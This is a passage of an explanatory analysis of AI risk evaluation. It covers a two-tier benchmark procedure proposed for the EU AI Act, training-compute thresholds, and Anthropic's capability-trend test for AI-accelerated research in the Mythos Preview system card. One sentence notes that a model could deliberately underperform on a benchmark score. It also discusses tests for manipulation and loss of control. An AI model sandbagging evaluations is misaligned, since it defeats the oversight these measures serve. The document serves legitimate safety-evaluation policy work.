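The Code also exempts developers from its security requirements for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from the weaker model. This holds only if the model is inferior at the dangerous task, which a lower general score does not guarantee.

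### Combining capability and safety triggers

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a two-tier procedure for deciding which models should count as posing a systemic risk. The study is one of a set of expert studies meant to inform how the EU applies the AI Act. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published it but does not endorse it as its own position.

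Vanschoren proposes testing models in two tiers. In the first, every general-purpose model undergoes a set of inexpensive capability benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model that falls below a minimum capability level and shows no warning signs is normally exempt from further tests. The second tier consists of more demanding tests for particular risks. It applies to models above the minimum level and to any model meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure. Vanschoren would have a group of experts set the minimum level and suggests revising the benchmarks about every six months.

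Adding a second trigger for the long test can catch as many dangerous models as lowering the cut-off on the general score, with far fewer long tests. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that general scores correlate only .30 with the dangerous skill. Suppose also that a short test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others, regardless of their general scores. An evaluator who runs the long test on every model that is flagged or has an above-median general score will test about 570 models and miss 6 dangerous ones. Using the general score alone, the evaluator would have to run about 840 long tests to miss only 6.

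This gain depends on the short test finding dangerous models that the general score misses. Many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a short test of that kind would mostly flag models already above the cut-off. For loss of control, Vanschoren's main example of an existing measure is METR's time horizon. The ECI predicts time horizons very well across several years of models, so this measure might add little to a general score.

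The first tier would directly check for two risks, manipulation and loss of control, but Vanschoren also describes tests for both as being at an early stage. It has no quick test for cyber or biological skills, so a small model trained specifically for hacking could have a low general score, raise no red flag and avoid the second tier, unless its developer declared a sensitive use. Vanschoren does warn that a model below the frontier may still help people carry out cyber attacks. Adding a short test for each of the four risks would close most of this gap.

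To set the minimum level, the experts would need results on both tiers from a broad set of models, including weak ones. Otherwise they could not estimate how many dangerous models the first tier misses. Evaluators usually run the most demanding tests on leading models, so they have the least data where the cut-off would lie.

### Training compute as a cruder measure

The AI Act uses an even simpler general measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, models trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) count as general-purpose models and have to meet transparency and copyright rules. Those trained with more than 10²⁵ currently also fall into the systemic risk category.

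Training compute has a practical advantage over a benchmark score because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A model also can't lower it by deliberately underperforming. But training compute doesn't reflect better training methods, distillation from a stronger model, or the computation a model uses when it answers, each of which can make a model more dangerous.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing becomes cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter raised this in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, letting developers contest the classification quickly, or adding criteria based on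 capability.

A compute threshold needs less supporting evidence if it is used only to determine who must look more closely. It must then be low enough to include nearly every dangerous model, and each false alarm leads to an unnecessary preliminary assessment. Little is known about how many dangerous models fall below 10²⁵ operations, because few evaluators run long tests on small models.

### Anthropic's trend in general capability

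Anthropic also uses a general score to detect whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its safety policy has a threshold for models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate progress, for example by doubling its pace. Because the company is concerned about a feedback loop in which better models help build still better ones, it tracks the trend in its internal version of the ECI in the system card for Mythos Preview.

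Anthropic argues that AI cannot be causing a speed-up if this trend shows that general capabilities are not improving any faster. If they are improving faster, the company has to investigate whether AI is the cause or whether more staff, better tools or more computing power explain it.

This argument requires evidence that a real speed-up would show in the index soon enough. If the public ECI's pace of 14 points a year doubled, a model released three months later would be only about 3.5 points above the old trend, roughly the margin of error in one model's score. AI could also be contributing a good deal while the trend stays straight. Suppose gains from human work fell from 14 points a year to 10 because the easiest improvements had run out, and AI made up the other 4. The index would show no acceleration, even though AI was responsible for more than a quarter of the progress.

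Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend, so the trend could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Recent models had also passed nearly all of the thresholds on Anthropic's direct tests, so those tests no longer gave evidence that a model fell short.

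Anthropic relied mainly on its experience using Mythos Preview in daily work. The officer responsible for the policy judged that the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Like a supervisor's rating, this evidence covers long and ambiguous projects that tests leave out, but it depends on a few people's opinions. Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily see the basis for the judgement.

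A general trend is more useful for this decision than for judging hacking or biological skills, because the pace of general progress is close to the outcome the threshold describes. But a steepening trend cannot show whether AI is the cause, or whether faster gains on benchmarks mean faster progress in research as a whole.

A developer could also take precautions before current models reach the threshold, based on the progress it expects. Like lowering a cut-off, this raises the risk of acting too early and reduces the risk of acting too late. If general capability began to improve twice as fast, a developer that waited for proof from current models would have less time to respond after getting it.
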